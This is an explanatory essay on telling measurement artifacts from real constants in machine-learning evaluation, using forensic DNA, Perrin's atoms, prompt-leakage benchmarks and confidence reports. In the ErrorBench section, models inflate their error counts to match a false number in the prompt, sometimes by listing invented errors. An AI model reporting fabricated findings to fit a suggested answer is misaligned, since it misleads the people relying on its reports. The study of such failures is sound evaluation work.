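# When every test returns the same number: measurement artifacts and real constants in machine learning

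## What an identical reading can mean

Machine-learning researchers judge their systems by numbers such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly, a grade out of ten, or the slope of a curve. Sometimes such a number is the same, or nearly the same, for models or tasks that ought to differ. The repeated value may be a real constant, a fact about how these systems behave. It may also be an *artifact*, a result that comes from the measuring instrument and not from the thing measured. It is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone, because they look alike in both cases. Other sciences and the German police faced this problem long before machine learning did.

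By early 2009, detectives in Germany, Austria and France had found the DNA of one unknown woman at about 40 crime scenes. Time magazine (2009) listed a cookie, a heroin syringe and a stolen car among the objects that carried it. Police suspected her of six killings, including one in 1993 and, most notoriously, the shooting of a young policewoman in Heilbronn in 2007, and the press called her the Phantom of Heilbronn. Her apparent crimes were an odd mix, ranging from murder to a school break-in. Her supposed accomplices included Slovaks, Serbs, Albanians and Romanians, with no pattern to them, and people convicted of two of the crimes denied that she existed. No camera had filmed her, and some witnesses thought she looked like a man.

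The hunt ended after investigators trying to identify a burned corpse tested the fingerprints on a male asylum seeker's old application and found the woman's DNA. When they repeated the test with a different cotton swab, her DNA was gone. Within days, officials had traced it to an innocent woman at a Bavarian packaging company that helped produce the swabs, the Lawrence Journal-World reported. Sterilizing a swab kills bacteria and viruses but does not destroy DNA, and the manufacturer said it had never certified these swabs for DNA analysis. Police in Bavaria, who bought their swabs from another factory, had never found the Phantom's DNA. *16 Years of Following False Clues*, published by Germany's national metrology institute (PTB), reports that the hunt took nearly 20,000 working hours and cost around 25 million euros.

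All forty matches had passed through the same kind of swab. The matches after the second therefore added very little evidence for one woman, though the total looked overwhelming. The more useful test kept the same object (the card) but changed the instrument (a different swab).

### The parts of an evaluation

A machine-learning evaluation also depends on measuring tools. Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, does school mathematics. The researcher needs test *items*, which are the questions, and a *prompt*, the text that presents each question along with any instructions. The model replies with a paragraph of working, and a small program called the *parser* extracts the final answer. A *grader* then scores the answer on a *scale*, such as right or wrong, or 1 to 10. For arithmetic, the grader can be a comparison with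 an answer key. For essays, it is often an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. The evaluation also involves *normalization*, which is rescaling numbers or rewriting answers in a standard form before comparing them, so that "1,200.00" and "1200" count as the same answer. Together these make up the *instrument*, which is everything that turns a system's behaviour into a number.

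Any of these parts can produce a repeated reading. A parser that records zero when it can't find the word "Answer" will give zero to both a strong model and a weak one if they write "Result" instead. *Prompt leakage* occurs when the prompt contains the value, or part of the answer, that the metric scores. *Saturation* means that readings cluster at one end of the scale, so different inputs get the same score. The *ceiling* and the *floor* are the highest and lowest scores the instrument can return, whatever the ability of the system under test. If six per cent of an answer key is wrong, every system that answers all the questions correctly will score 94 per cent.

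Two other causes of identical readings lie partly in the model. A *default output* is the answer a model tends to give regardless of the question, so the reading repeats because the items never engaged the ability they were meant to test. *Contamination* means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. Models that have memorized the same items can get the same score even if they would score differently on new ones.

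Experimenters have two old defences against this. One is the *null control*, a run that shows what the instrument reads when the thing to be measured is absent. National Geographic's *Contaminomics* (2014) explains the idea with an imaginary scientist who finds the microbe *Bradyrhizobium* in every patient with some disease, then runs the same procedure on a tube of sterile water and finds it there too, because it was in the laboratory chemicals. A team led by Susannah Salter and Alan Walker found that real DNA extraction kits almost always carry low levels of microbial DNA, and listed around 100 microbes that regularly turn up this way. According to Imperial College London's *Contaminated samples point the finger at the wrong suspects*, the study also identified 20 published papers whose organisms may never have been in the original samples.

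A *positive control* is a run on inputs known to differ, which shows whether the instrument can register a difference. An LLM judge fails this control if it gives 7 out of 10 both to a good essay and to the same essay with its sentences in random order.

### Luck, constant or artifact

A repeated reading has three possible explanations. The quantity may vary and the readings match by chance, the quantity may really be constant, or the instrument may supply the value. In the Heilbronn case, the matching DNA profiles could have come from many offenders whose profiles happened to coincide, from one woman who was at every crime scene, or from contaminated swabs.

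A small calculation shows how well agreement between tests can distinguish these explanations. The figures are made up, and only their rough sizes matter. Before running five tests, a researcher gives probability 0.90 to a quantity that varies, 0.02 to a real constant and 0.08 to an artifact. All five tests then return the same reading. If the quantity varies over ten equally likely values, each of the other four readings has a one in ten chance of matching the first, so all four match with probability 0.0001. A real constant would produce five equal readings with probability 0.8, since noise sometimes spoils a match, and an artifact would produce them with probability 0.9.

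To apply Bayes' rule, the researcher multiplies each prior by the matching probability, then divides each product by the total. The products are 0.00009 for luck, 0.016 for the constant and 0.072 for the artifact, which total 0.08809. The third column of figures below gives the results. The last column adds a null control, in which the researcher feeds the instrument a blank input and the reading changes. The probability of that change is 0.98 if the cause is a real constant or luck, but only 0.1 if it is an artifact.

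| Explanation | Prior | Chance of five equal readings | After five equal readings | After the reading also changes on a blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity varies, match is luck | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Real constant | 0.02 | 0.8 | 18% | 68% |
| Artifact | 0.08 | 0.9 | 82% | 31% |

The agreement between the five tests all but rules out luck, which was by far the most probable explanation at the start. It hardly helps to decide between a constant and an artifact, because agreement has a probability of 0.8 if the number is a real constant and 0.9 if it is an artifact. A reader who thinks the priors are unfair to the constant can start the two at equal odds, and the five tests then leave them at 47 to 53. Running more tests of the same kind would not help. If every batch of five had these same probabilities, ten agreeing batches would lower the constant's share to about 7 per cent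 under the original priors.

The single blank run shifts the probabilities far more, because its ratio is 0.98 to 0.1, or nearly ten to one. If the reading had stayed the same on the blank, the probability of an artifact would have risen to 99.5 per cent.

An artifact can disappear on a blank, as the Phantom case shows. Before the case closed, Time reported that forensic analysts in Stuttgart had been testing unused swabs for the woman's DNA and had so far found none. Investigators were already considering that only certain batches carried it, in which case a run of unused swabs would sometimes all test clean. In machine learning, an LLM judge might give every real essay a 7 and still give an empty page a 0. A null control is strong evidence, but it can miss a fault that appears only when there is something to measure.

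Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found that unanimous results can reduce confidence in the hypothesis they support. In their simplest example, a Roman pot found in Britain is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive 70 per cent of the time on British clay and 30 per cent on Italian. However, the makers of one pot in a hundred added the element during production, and those pots test positive 90 per cent of the time, whichever country they came from. As the same pot is tested repeatedly, the first few positives favour Britain, and confidence peaks at about 95 per cent after five. Further positives increasingly suggest that the element was added, because ordinary British clay should sometimes test negative. Confidence in a British origin falls to 90 per cent after ten straight positives and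 about 62 per cent after twenty, and eventually returns to the initial 50 per cent.

The same effect appears in police line-ups. Gunn and colleagues took from earlier experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time, and estimated that a witness picks out an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. They then supposed that one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that 90 per cent of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. With even prior odds, confidence in guilt begins to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95 per cent. Gunn and colleagues admit that the model is crude, since every line-up in it is either fair or severely biased, and a graded bias would change the curves. But I think that with any reasonable choice of curve, the rate of hidden faults would still limit how much confidence repeated agreement can provide.

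Their last example makes that limit exact. Cryptographic software often checks whether a large number is prime with a test that lets a non-prime through at most one time in four. Repeating the test *k* times should cut the risk to 4<sup>−k</sup>. But a memory error may have altered the program so that it accepts everything. If that has happened with probability *p*, the risk of a wrong acceptance is

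4<sup>−k</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*,

which never falls below *p*, however large *k* becomes. For code that has sat a month in ordinary memory, Gunn and colleagues put *p* at about 2.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. That sounds tiny, but the usual security target is 2<sup>−128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup>. Repetition wears down random error and leaves the fault exactly where it was.

### Many instruments on one object

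Agreement can still be useful evidence. One of the great arguments in the history of physics rightly relied on it.

In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Jean Perrin set out to show that atoms and molecules are real. In the best-known part of his case, as *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories* (2020) recounts, he described thirteen different procedures for determining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole, a standard quantity of a substance. Some procedures started from the behaviour of gases, one from the blue of the sky, and several from Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. The resulting values were close to one another.

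Einstein had supplied the formula for the jiggling. Softbites' *Putting the controversy over atomic-molecular theory to rest* gives it as

⟨Δx²⟩ = *RTτ* / (3π*ηNr*),

where the left side is the average squared distance a grain moves in one direction during a time *τ*, *R* is the gas constant, *T* the temperature, *η* the liquid's viscosity and *r* the grain's radius. An experimenter can measure everything here except *N*, and so can solve for it. Perrin also let grains settle and counted them at different heights. They thin out upwards, as air does on a mountain, and the rate of thinning yields *N* by a different formula.

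Both methods depend on the size of the grains. If the experimenter overestimates the radius by 10 per cent, the jiggling formula gives a value of *N* about 9 per cent too low, because it contains the radius once. The settling formula gives a value about 25 per cent too low, because it contains the grain's volume, and hence the cube of the radius. The same error would therefore make the two results disagree, and it would not affect the methods based on gases and on the sky, which involve no grains. A single fault could not easily have produced Perrin's agreement, because it would have had to make thirteen different calculations give the same number.

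The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that such agreement "would be miraculous" if matter were not made of atoms and molecules. Stegenga and Menon (2017) quote him in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, beside a similar argument from Ian Hacking about microscopes. Hacking argued that we should believe a speck under the lens is part of the cell, and not an artifact of the optics, because different kinds of microscope show it and they work by "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". William Wimsatt, in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), traced the practice of using several means of determination to "triangulate" on one thing back to Aristotle, and used the word *robust* for whatever stays the same across them.

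The design of the comparison matters more than the number of matches. Perrin used many instruments to measure one object, while the German police used one instrument on many objects. Most machine-learning comparisons are like the police's, because they test many models on one benchmark (a fixed set of test items with its own grader). In that design, an artifact would produce agreement almost as surely as a real constant would. With many instruments, an artifact would produce disagreement, since each instrument's faults skew its results differently. *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* (Kuorikoski and Marchionni) argues that triangulation is valuable because it controls for the likely errors of particular procedures.

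If the five equal readings in the earlier calculation had come from five instruments with unrelated faults, those faults would have agreed only by luck. The probability of a match from an artifact would then fall from 0.9 to 0.0001. With the same priors, the probability that the constant is real would rise from 18 per cent to above 99 per cent.

### When independent methods share a fault

That 99 per cent depends on the methods being unrelated, and experimenters are often wrong about whether they are. Wimsatt, quoted by Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen, requires "at least some partial independence" among the methods and warns of "illusory robustness" where researchers presume independence on thin evidence.

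Stegenga and Menon describe how biologists made this mistake in the 1960s with the mesosome, a supposed organ of bacterial cells. In 1960 Fitz-James reported seeing it under electron and light microscopes, in cells fixed in several ways, and in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists purified mesosomes and spent years trying to find their function. Most scientists now think that preparing the samples created them. The microscopes may have relied on unrelated physics, but the samples had gone through a shared technique, which Stegenga and Menon call an inferential bottleneck.

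Finding a possible artifact weakens the evidence for a conclusion without providing evidence against it. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that passes inherited traits between certain bacteria: its chemical composition, its reactions to two sets of enzymes, its absorption of ultraviolet light, its movement in an electric field and its molecular weight. Critics replied that all six tests used the same purified extract, which might contain up to 5 per cent protein that nobody could detect. They were right that six tests on one extract cannot rule out a fault in the extract, but the conclusion about DNA was also correct.

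Even a modest suspicion that the instruments share a fault weakens the case for a real constant. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the five instruments share one, the probability that the constant is real falls from above 99 per cent to about 69 per cent, roughly what it was with a single null control.

Stegenga and Menon also show that it is not enough for two methods to have no parts in common. In their example, a murderer is equally likely to have come from La Jolla or from elsewhere. Blond hair is more common among the La Jolla suspects (60 per cent against 40), and so is type A blood, by the same margin. Each clue alone points to La Jolla. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both, against 40 per cent of the others, so the two clues together cut the probability of La Jolla to one third, even though hair analysis and blood analysis have nothing in common as techniques.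 The argument needs the clues to be independent *given* the hypothesis, and also given its falsity. In general, one can multiply their likelihood ratios, as the simple calculations do, only if both conditions hold. Stegenga and Menon concede that experimenters can rarely check this directly.

Robert Hudson is more hostile to this style of argument. In *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, Hudson (2026) objects that one could rerun the same experiment with trivial changes, call each run independent given the truth of the claim, and accumulate support without learning anything new. This seems to me to show less than Hudson wants. If the claim is false and a fault in the experiment produced the first result, the rerun will probably repeat it, so the runs are not independent given falsity, and Stegenga and Menon's conditions already exclude them. Hudson's other example is harder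 to dismiss. Salmon had imagined witnesses who all report the same licence number for a taxi, which seems to show that the number is right. Hudson supposes that the driver can switch the plate to display false characters. Ten honest witnesses with good eyesight will then agree and all be wrong. They amount to one instrument, even though they are different people standing in different places, because they all read the same false plate.

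Stegenga, reviewing Hudson's earlier book *Seeing Things* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, wrote that this kind of reasoning "can be useful though it is fallible", which seems right. Perrin's case is still about as strong as such arguments get, though philosophers still dispute what it proved. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, argues that the familiar story distorts both the work and its significance. *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories* defends the argument as exceptionally strong, and adds that Perrin used the agreement to support each method's assumptions as well as the value of *N*.

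It is easy to run several language models and count their votes, but a fault they share can go unnoticed when they agree. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents read from a common feed of information. Under majority voting, the agents accepted rumours more than half the time. Adding a judge with access to the original material did not bring the rate below half. Agents could explain the same conclusion in different ways while still relying on one connection that nobody had verified. The paper recommends that such systems record which evidence supports a conclusion and which links an agent added, so that a later agent can tell whether a claim has a second source or has only been repeated.

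## Error counts that repeat the number in the prompt

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) introduces ErrorBench, a test of prompt leakage in which language models look for grammatical errors and report how many they found, sometimes after being given a number in the prompt. On one version, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored 0.821. Anyone can calculate that score by hand without running a model, so it isn't evidence of a shared limit on how well these models proofread.

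### The test

Yang took essays by English learners from CoNLL-2014, a public grammar-correction competition, and cut them into four-sentence passages. A human annotator had already marked the errors. Yang dropped 20 passages that spanned two essays, which left 123, with three to seven errors each. Six models answered five prompts on every passage, giving 3,690 responses.

A standing instruction told the models to list every grammatical error they found, one per line, and then give the total. The blind prompt asked whether the text had any errors. The informed prompt said it did but gave no number. The other three prompts gave a number: the annotator's count *N* in the true-count prompt, *N* + 2 in the high-count prompt and *N* − 2 in the low-count prompt.

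*Count bias* is the number of errors a model reports minus the number the annotator marked. *Count-F1* adapts a common score, F1, which combines precision (the share of reported items that are right) with recall (the share of right items that the system reported). Count-F1 applies the formula to the totals alone. If a model reports *R* errors in a passage that has *N*, the smaller of the two numbers counts as hits, any surplus as false alarms and any shortfall as misses. This works out as

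Count-F1 = 2 · min(*R*, *N*) / (*R* + *N*).

The formula doesn't account for which errors the model found, so a model that lists five imaginary errors in a passage with five real ones gets a perfect score of 1.

### Deriving 0.821 without a model

A program that never reads the passage and just repeats the number in the prompt as its total would report *N* + 2 errors under the high-count prompt and score 2*N* / (2*N* + 2), or *N* / (*N* + 1). Under the low-count prompt, it would report *N* − 2 errors and score (*N* − 2) / (*N* − 1). Averaging these scores over the passages gives the program's overall score.

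| Errors in passage (*N*) | Passages | Score for reporting *N* + 2 | Score for reporting *N* − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 28 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 23 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| 6 | 26 | 0.857 | 0.800 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.875 | 0.833 |
| **Average** | 123 | **0.821** | **0.705** |

The next table sets this program beside the scores that Yang measured.

| System | Blind | True count | High count | Low count |
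|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that repeats the number | – | 1.000 | 0.821 | 0.705 |
| GPT-4o | 0.814 | 0.996 | 0.821 | 0.737 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.582 | 0.988 | 0.821 | 0.721 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.858 | 0.999 | 0.821 | 0.754 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.758 | 0.993 | 0.819 | 0.741 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.694 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.582 | 0.599 | 0.589 | 0.546 |

Under the high-count prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 reported exactly two errors too many on all 123 passages. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average bias of 1.976, and all three models' scores round to 0.821. Under the blind prompt, their scores ranged from 0.582 to 0.858. The false number removed that difference and raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.24. GPT-5.4 reports about seven errors too many per passage under the blind prompt, so reporting only two too many looks like an improvement.

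The value 0.821 therefore depends on the mix of passages. If every passage had three errors, the models would have tied at 0.750, and if every passage had seven, they would have tied at 0.875. In a second run, on 83 of the passages, the two GPT models tied again at 0.834. Yang pooled the errors of all the passages for that score, and the number-repeating program would get the same score if the passages averaged about five errors.

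With the low-count prompt, a model that always repeated the suggested number would score 0.705. The GPT and Claude models scored between 0.721 and 0.754 because they did not always repeat it. On average they reported 1.3 to 1.7 errors too few, whereas repeating the suggested number would have made them two short. Any count between the suggested number and the true one earns a higher score than the suggested number does. In a passage with three errors where the prompt suggests one, a model that reports two scores 0.8 instead of 0.5.

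The standing instruction to list every error is a likely reason for these lapses. A model can reach a high number by padding its list, but to match a low one it has to disobey that instruction and leave out errors it has found. GPT-5.4 had the lowest score of the four, although it came closest to the true count on average. Its counts under this prompt varied far more than the others' did, so it probably overshot badly on a few passages, which moved its average bias towards zero without improving its score.

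### How far each model followed the number

Comparing each model's counts under the two false prompts gives a cleaner measure, because the error counts stated in those prompts differ by exactly four. The reported count moved by 3.74 errors in GPT-4o, 3.61 in Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.54 in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.28 in GPT-5.4, or 82 to 94 per cent of the difference. The informed prompt moved the average count by less than one error in every model, so the shift came from the number itself rather than the hint that errors exist.

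The error counts from the two Gemini models moved by only 0.21 and 0.14, but both models reported too few errors under all five prompts. Under the blind prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 2.1 too few errors per passage and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 2.8 too few. A model that always listed three errors would also be unaffected by the number in the prompt, even if it read the passages poorly. As Yang points out, the experiment does not distinguish resistance to the number from a tendency to report few errors.

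In the second run, Yang also asked for a corrected version of the text and allowed longer outputs. Giving the true count in the prompt then raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's Count-F1 from 0.68 to 0.91, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.83 to 0.93. Some of the gain may come from formatting, because Yang scored a missing count as a failure. Even so, the gain is another reason to think the flat response in the main run was due at least partly to the set-up.

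### A better count with little better proofreading

Yang describes one passage in which the annotator marked four errors. Under the blind prompt, GPT-4o reported a single error, "theirselves" for "themselves". When the prompt gave the number as six, GPT-4o reported six. It kept the first error and added four complaints about spaces before punctuation marks and one about the article "a" before "depression", which has no article in the passage. It found none of the other three errors the annotator had marked.

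Yang classes all five additions as inventions. The article is one, but the four about spaces are open to some doubt, because CoNLL's annotated files put a space before each punctuation mark, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported similar errors in another passage under the blind prompt. If the models' input contained these spaces, GPT-4o was padding its list with trivial errors instead of inventing them.

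A low number had the opposite effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage where the annotator had marked four errors, the model listed 11 under the blind prompt and two when the prompt gave the number two.

In a more systematic second run, Yang used ERRANT, a program that compares a text with its correction and lists the edits, to extract each model's changes. Yang then scored these edits against those of two annotators with F<sub>0.5</sub>, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall. Replacing the blind prompt with one that gave the true count raised Count-F1 by 0.22 on average, but the edit score by only 0.04. GPT-5.4's Count-F1 rose from 0.584 to 1.000, while its edit score rose from 0.479 to 0.546.

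The two scores are on different scales, so the raw gains are only roughly comparable. Yang resampled the passages 1,000 times to see whether the gap between the gains could be due to chance. The gap stayed above zero at the 95 per cent level for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The three models that tied at 0.821 also differed widely in skill. Yang checked whether the errors that the models described in the main run overlapped with the annotator's edits. On this rougher score, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 0.408 under the high-count prompt, GPT-4o got 0.326 and GPT-5.4 got 0.170. All six models did best on it under the low-count prompt, presumably because a model allowed to list only a few errors lists the ones it is most confident in. On the edit score from the second run, though, only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best under that prompt.

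Real evaluations sometimes leak a count too. In MEDIQA-CORR 2024, a competition in correcting clinical notes, each note contained at most one medical error, and the organizers included this fact in the prompt for their GPT-4 baseline. Yang does not claim that the practice is widespread.

### Anchoring, imitation or obedience

At least three explanations could account for why a model's count follows the number in the prompt. *Anchoring*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in people in 1974, means starting from a given number and adjusting it too little. In *imitation*, the model repeats a number because it has just appeared in the text. In *obedience*, the model treats the number as an instruction, or as information from someone who knows, and makes its answer fit. Yang changed only the number, and all three explanations predict that the count will follow it.

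Some details suggest obedience rather than anchoring. The GPT and Claude models repeated the high number exactly in 93 to 100 per cent of their answers, whereas an anchored judge usually gives a number between the anchor and an independent estimate. GPT-4o also produced six items to match the total of six, rather than only copying the number into the last line. But one case study and a set of exact matches are weak evidence about what happens inside a model.

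A better test uses a number that nobody could mistake for advice. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked 11 models questions such as the weight of a pelican, with and without a remark that a slot machine had stopped on 114. In other questions they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some figure, and then asked for the answer itself. For these they used an index from psychology:

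anchor index = |median answer after the high figure − median answer after the low figure| / |high figure − low figure|.

It is 0 if the figure has no effect and 1 if the answers change by as much as the figure does. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. The same calculation on ErrorBench, using means instead of medians, gives 0.82 to 0.94 for the GPT and Claude models.

Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the shift was statistically significant and large. Between 22 and 61 per cent of questions met both criteria overall, depending on the model, and the shares were lowest for models that reason at length before answering. The irrelevant remarks had much less effect on the stronger models. GPT-4o was susceptible on 13 per cent of the slot-machine questions and 37 per cent of the higher-or-lower questions. These shares may be somewhat too high, because the index ignores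 the direction of the shift, so a model that moved away from the figure could count as anchored.

Newer models show the same split. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models figures that were 1.5 times too high or too low and said they came from either an unrelated random-number generator or a reliable reference source. On a logarithmic version of the index, the random figures had only a small effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the index was about 0.95. Its estimates moved almost all the way to a number it had no reason to follow, so obedience can't fully explain the effect in every model.

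The small effects also need careful interpretation, because a figure in the prompt may not influence a model that can already answer the question. In preliminary trials, GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer so many questions that Jhang dropped its planned anchoring tests. This doesn't apply to ErrorBench, where a model has to work out the count from the passage.

The form of the answer also matters. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. In separate experiments on probability problems, smaller answer scales sharply reduced how often the answer matched a number in the prompt, but the answers became less accurate, so a drop in copying does not prove better judgement.

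A number in the prompt can change the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, as well as the answer it finally gives. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) calculated the probability that six small open models assigned to every answer from 0 to 100 per cent. The questions followed Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, in which a wheel of fortune stops on a low or a high number before people estimate a percentage. The high number mostly shifted the whole distribution upwards, by amounts that varied widely between models. Valencia-Clavijo does not conclude that the models share the human mechanism.

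### Sample values in confidence prompts

Prompts often contain numbers that nobody intended as information. When researchers ask a model how confident it is, they may explain the scale with a sample value. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) asked for a number between 0 and 1 and gave the example that 0.85 means 85 per cent confident. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) defines 0, 70 and 100. A grading template in *Taming Variability* (2025) includes a model output with a score of 88.6 already filled in.

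If models simply copied these values, their reported confidences would cluster around them whatever the question. Some of Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When the prompt asked for an answer and a confidence together, the three larger Qwen2.5 models reported average confidences between 85 and 89 per cent, whether a question had one, two, four or six correct answers. But Llama-3.1-8B averaged 96 per cent under the same prompt. Its averages ranged from 27 to 38 per cent under another prompt, which contained the same 0.85 but asked it to assess an answer it had already given. The sample value alone cannot explain both of Llama's results.

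Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, may have run into this problem with Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The prompt was a few-shot template, which shows the model worked examples before the real question. The model gave its confidence as about 90 per cent almost every time, even on pictures so dark that its accuracy fell from 99 to 22 per cent. Ferdous acknowledges that the template may be partly responsible, and that only a comparison of different prompts could settle it.

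No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of the 0.85. The closest is in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which varied the confidence scores in worked examples on a scale from 0 to 10. When two examples had identical scores, the models' reported confidence tended to cluster in a narrow range. Very high example scores raised it. Sample values can therefore change reported confidence, at least when they appear in worked examples.

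Sample values in the prompt are not the only cause of high reports. Zhang and colleagues gave a sample confidence of 2 out of 10 to models with extra training in following instructions, and the models still tended to report values near the top of the scale. Confidence reports can also cluster when the prompt has no sample value.

An easy experiment could test whether the model is repeating the number in the prompt. A researcher would ask the same model the same questions with a sample value of 0.35, with 0.85 and with none, and see whether the cluster of answers moves. Until someone runs this experiment, answers clustered near 0.85 from a prompt that contains 0.85 are weak evidence of the model's confidence.

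## Confidence reports and survey answers that hardly vary

The simplest way to estimate how far to trust a language model's answer is to ask the model to follow it with a number, usually from 0 to 100, for how confident it is. Researchers call this number *verbalized confidence*. A program can use it to decide which answers to show and which to send to a person for checking, but only if the number differs between right and wrong answers. If a model reports 95 every time, the program can't use the number to tell them apart, even if 95 per cent of the answers are right. When a model reports the same value for most answers, that value may be a default output.

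In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) looked for confidence values that models favour, using a prompt that contains no sample value and gives only the ends of the scale, 0 for no confidence and 100 for absolute certainty. Six models answered 3,136 questions from three public tests: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

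| Model | Favourite value | Share of reports | Share of top three values | Accuracy at the favourite | Overall accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 85% | 81% | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 79% | 76% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 83% | 79% | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 76% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 79% | 78% | 0.79 |
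| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 71% | 68% | 0.74 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79 per cent of the questions where it reported certainty, only one percentage point above its accuracy on all questions. The other models were also overconfident, by 10 to 29 points, at the confidence values they reported most often.

Dai and Wang measured the spread of the reports by their entropy, which is zero if a model always gives the same number and 6.66 bits if it gives all 101 numbers equally often. They reported entropies from 0.95 bits (Gemini) to 1.88 bits (Maverick) for the six models. The Gemini figure is too low to fit the table, because a split of 68.4, 23.7 and 7.9 per cent already has an entropy of 1.16 bits. But the reports are still clearly clustered, because the table limits every model's entropy to less than half of 6.66 bits.

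### Changing the scale

If a model's confidence reports came from some inner state, changing the scale should change the numbers but not which answers the model is more confident in, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius thermometers agree about which day was hotter. Dai and Wang tried 12 other scales, each time telling the model what the two ends meant.

Some of the scales had odd limits, such as 0 to 73. On that scale, 69 and 73 correspond to 95 and 100 on the usual one, and neither is a multiple of five. Only about a fifth of the numbers from 0 to 73 are multiples of five, but they made up 71 to 83 per cent of each model's reports. If Gemini was as certain as before, it should have reported 73 on about two thirds of the questions, but at most 18 per cent of its reports were 73. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9 and 21 per cent of reports fell well outside the permitted range.

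The odd limits also show that Gemini was not simply copying its most common value, 100, from the top of the scale given in the prompt, as some models did with error counts. When the top was 97, about 94 per cent of its reports were multiples of five, so at most about 6 per cent could have been copies of the 97.

A model that favours round numbers may still be reporting an inner state, just as a weather forecaster who rounds to the nearest ten per cent still knows something about the weather. Raising the bottom of the scale is a stricter test. If 60 means no confidence and 100 means certainty, a model that reports an inner state should compress its answers into the upper 40 points, so that they cover the same share of the new range as they did of the old one. A model that repeats habitual numbers should keep reporting 90 and 95, which would cover a larger share of the shorter range.

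The models did neither. The middle 90 per cent of GPT-5.2's reports covered about 12 points on the usual scale and about 3 points on the scale from 60 to 100. Qwen3-30B's spread shrank from about 8 points to little more than 1. The reports also became less informative. Dai and Wang measured this with the *M-ratio*, which is 1 if the reports carry all the information about correctness that the model's task performance suggests it has, and 0 if they carry none. GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. Raising the bottom of the scale only to 20 made no significant difference to any model.

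The average M-ratio, over the six models and a seventh, rose from 0.76 on a 0–100 scale to 0.82 on a 0–20 scale, then fell to 0.70 on a 0–5 scale. The rise is surprising because merging neighbouring values can lose information but can't add any. If the reports accurately reflected an inner state, the coarser scale should have done no better. The 0–20 scale probably helped by making the models less likely to choose round numbers. On MMLU, multiples of five fell from 94 to 61 per cent of GPT-5.2's reports.

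But part of the gain may come from the metric. To calculate the M-ratio, Dai and Wang counted a report as high if it was above 90 per cent of the range, or above 95 per cent in a second version. On the 0–5 scale, only a 5 counts as high in either version. On the 0–100 scale, a 95 counts as high in the first version but not in the second. Changing the scale therefore changes where the cutoff falls among the models' favourite values.

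The results also contain some suspicious repetition. The gain from the 0–20 scale in GPT-5.2 is exactly 0.03 at three levels of output randomness and under two rewordings of the prompt. Dai and Wang take this as a sign of robustness, but ordinary noise should have changed such a small difference at least slightly. It is harder to explain why every model, at the confidence value it reports most often, is exactly four points less accurate on GSM8K than on MMLU, and exactly four points less accurate again on TruthfulQA. Overall accuracy, though, falls by anywhere from one to ten points between the same tests. The twelve identical four-point drops look more like a product of the analysis than a fact about the six models. Until someone repeats the experiment, the advantage of the 0–20 scale is best treated as promising but not established.

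### The signal behind the favourite value

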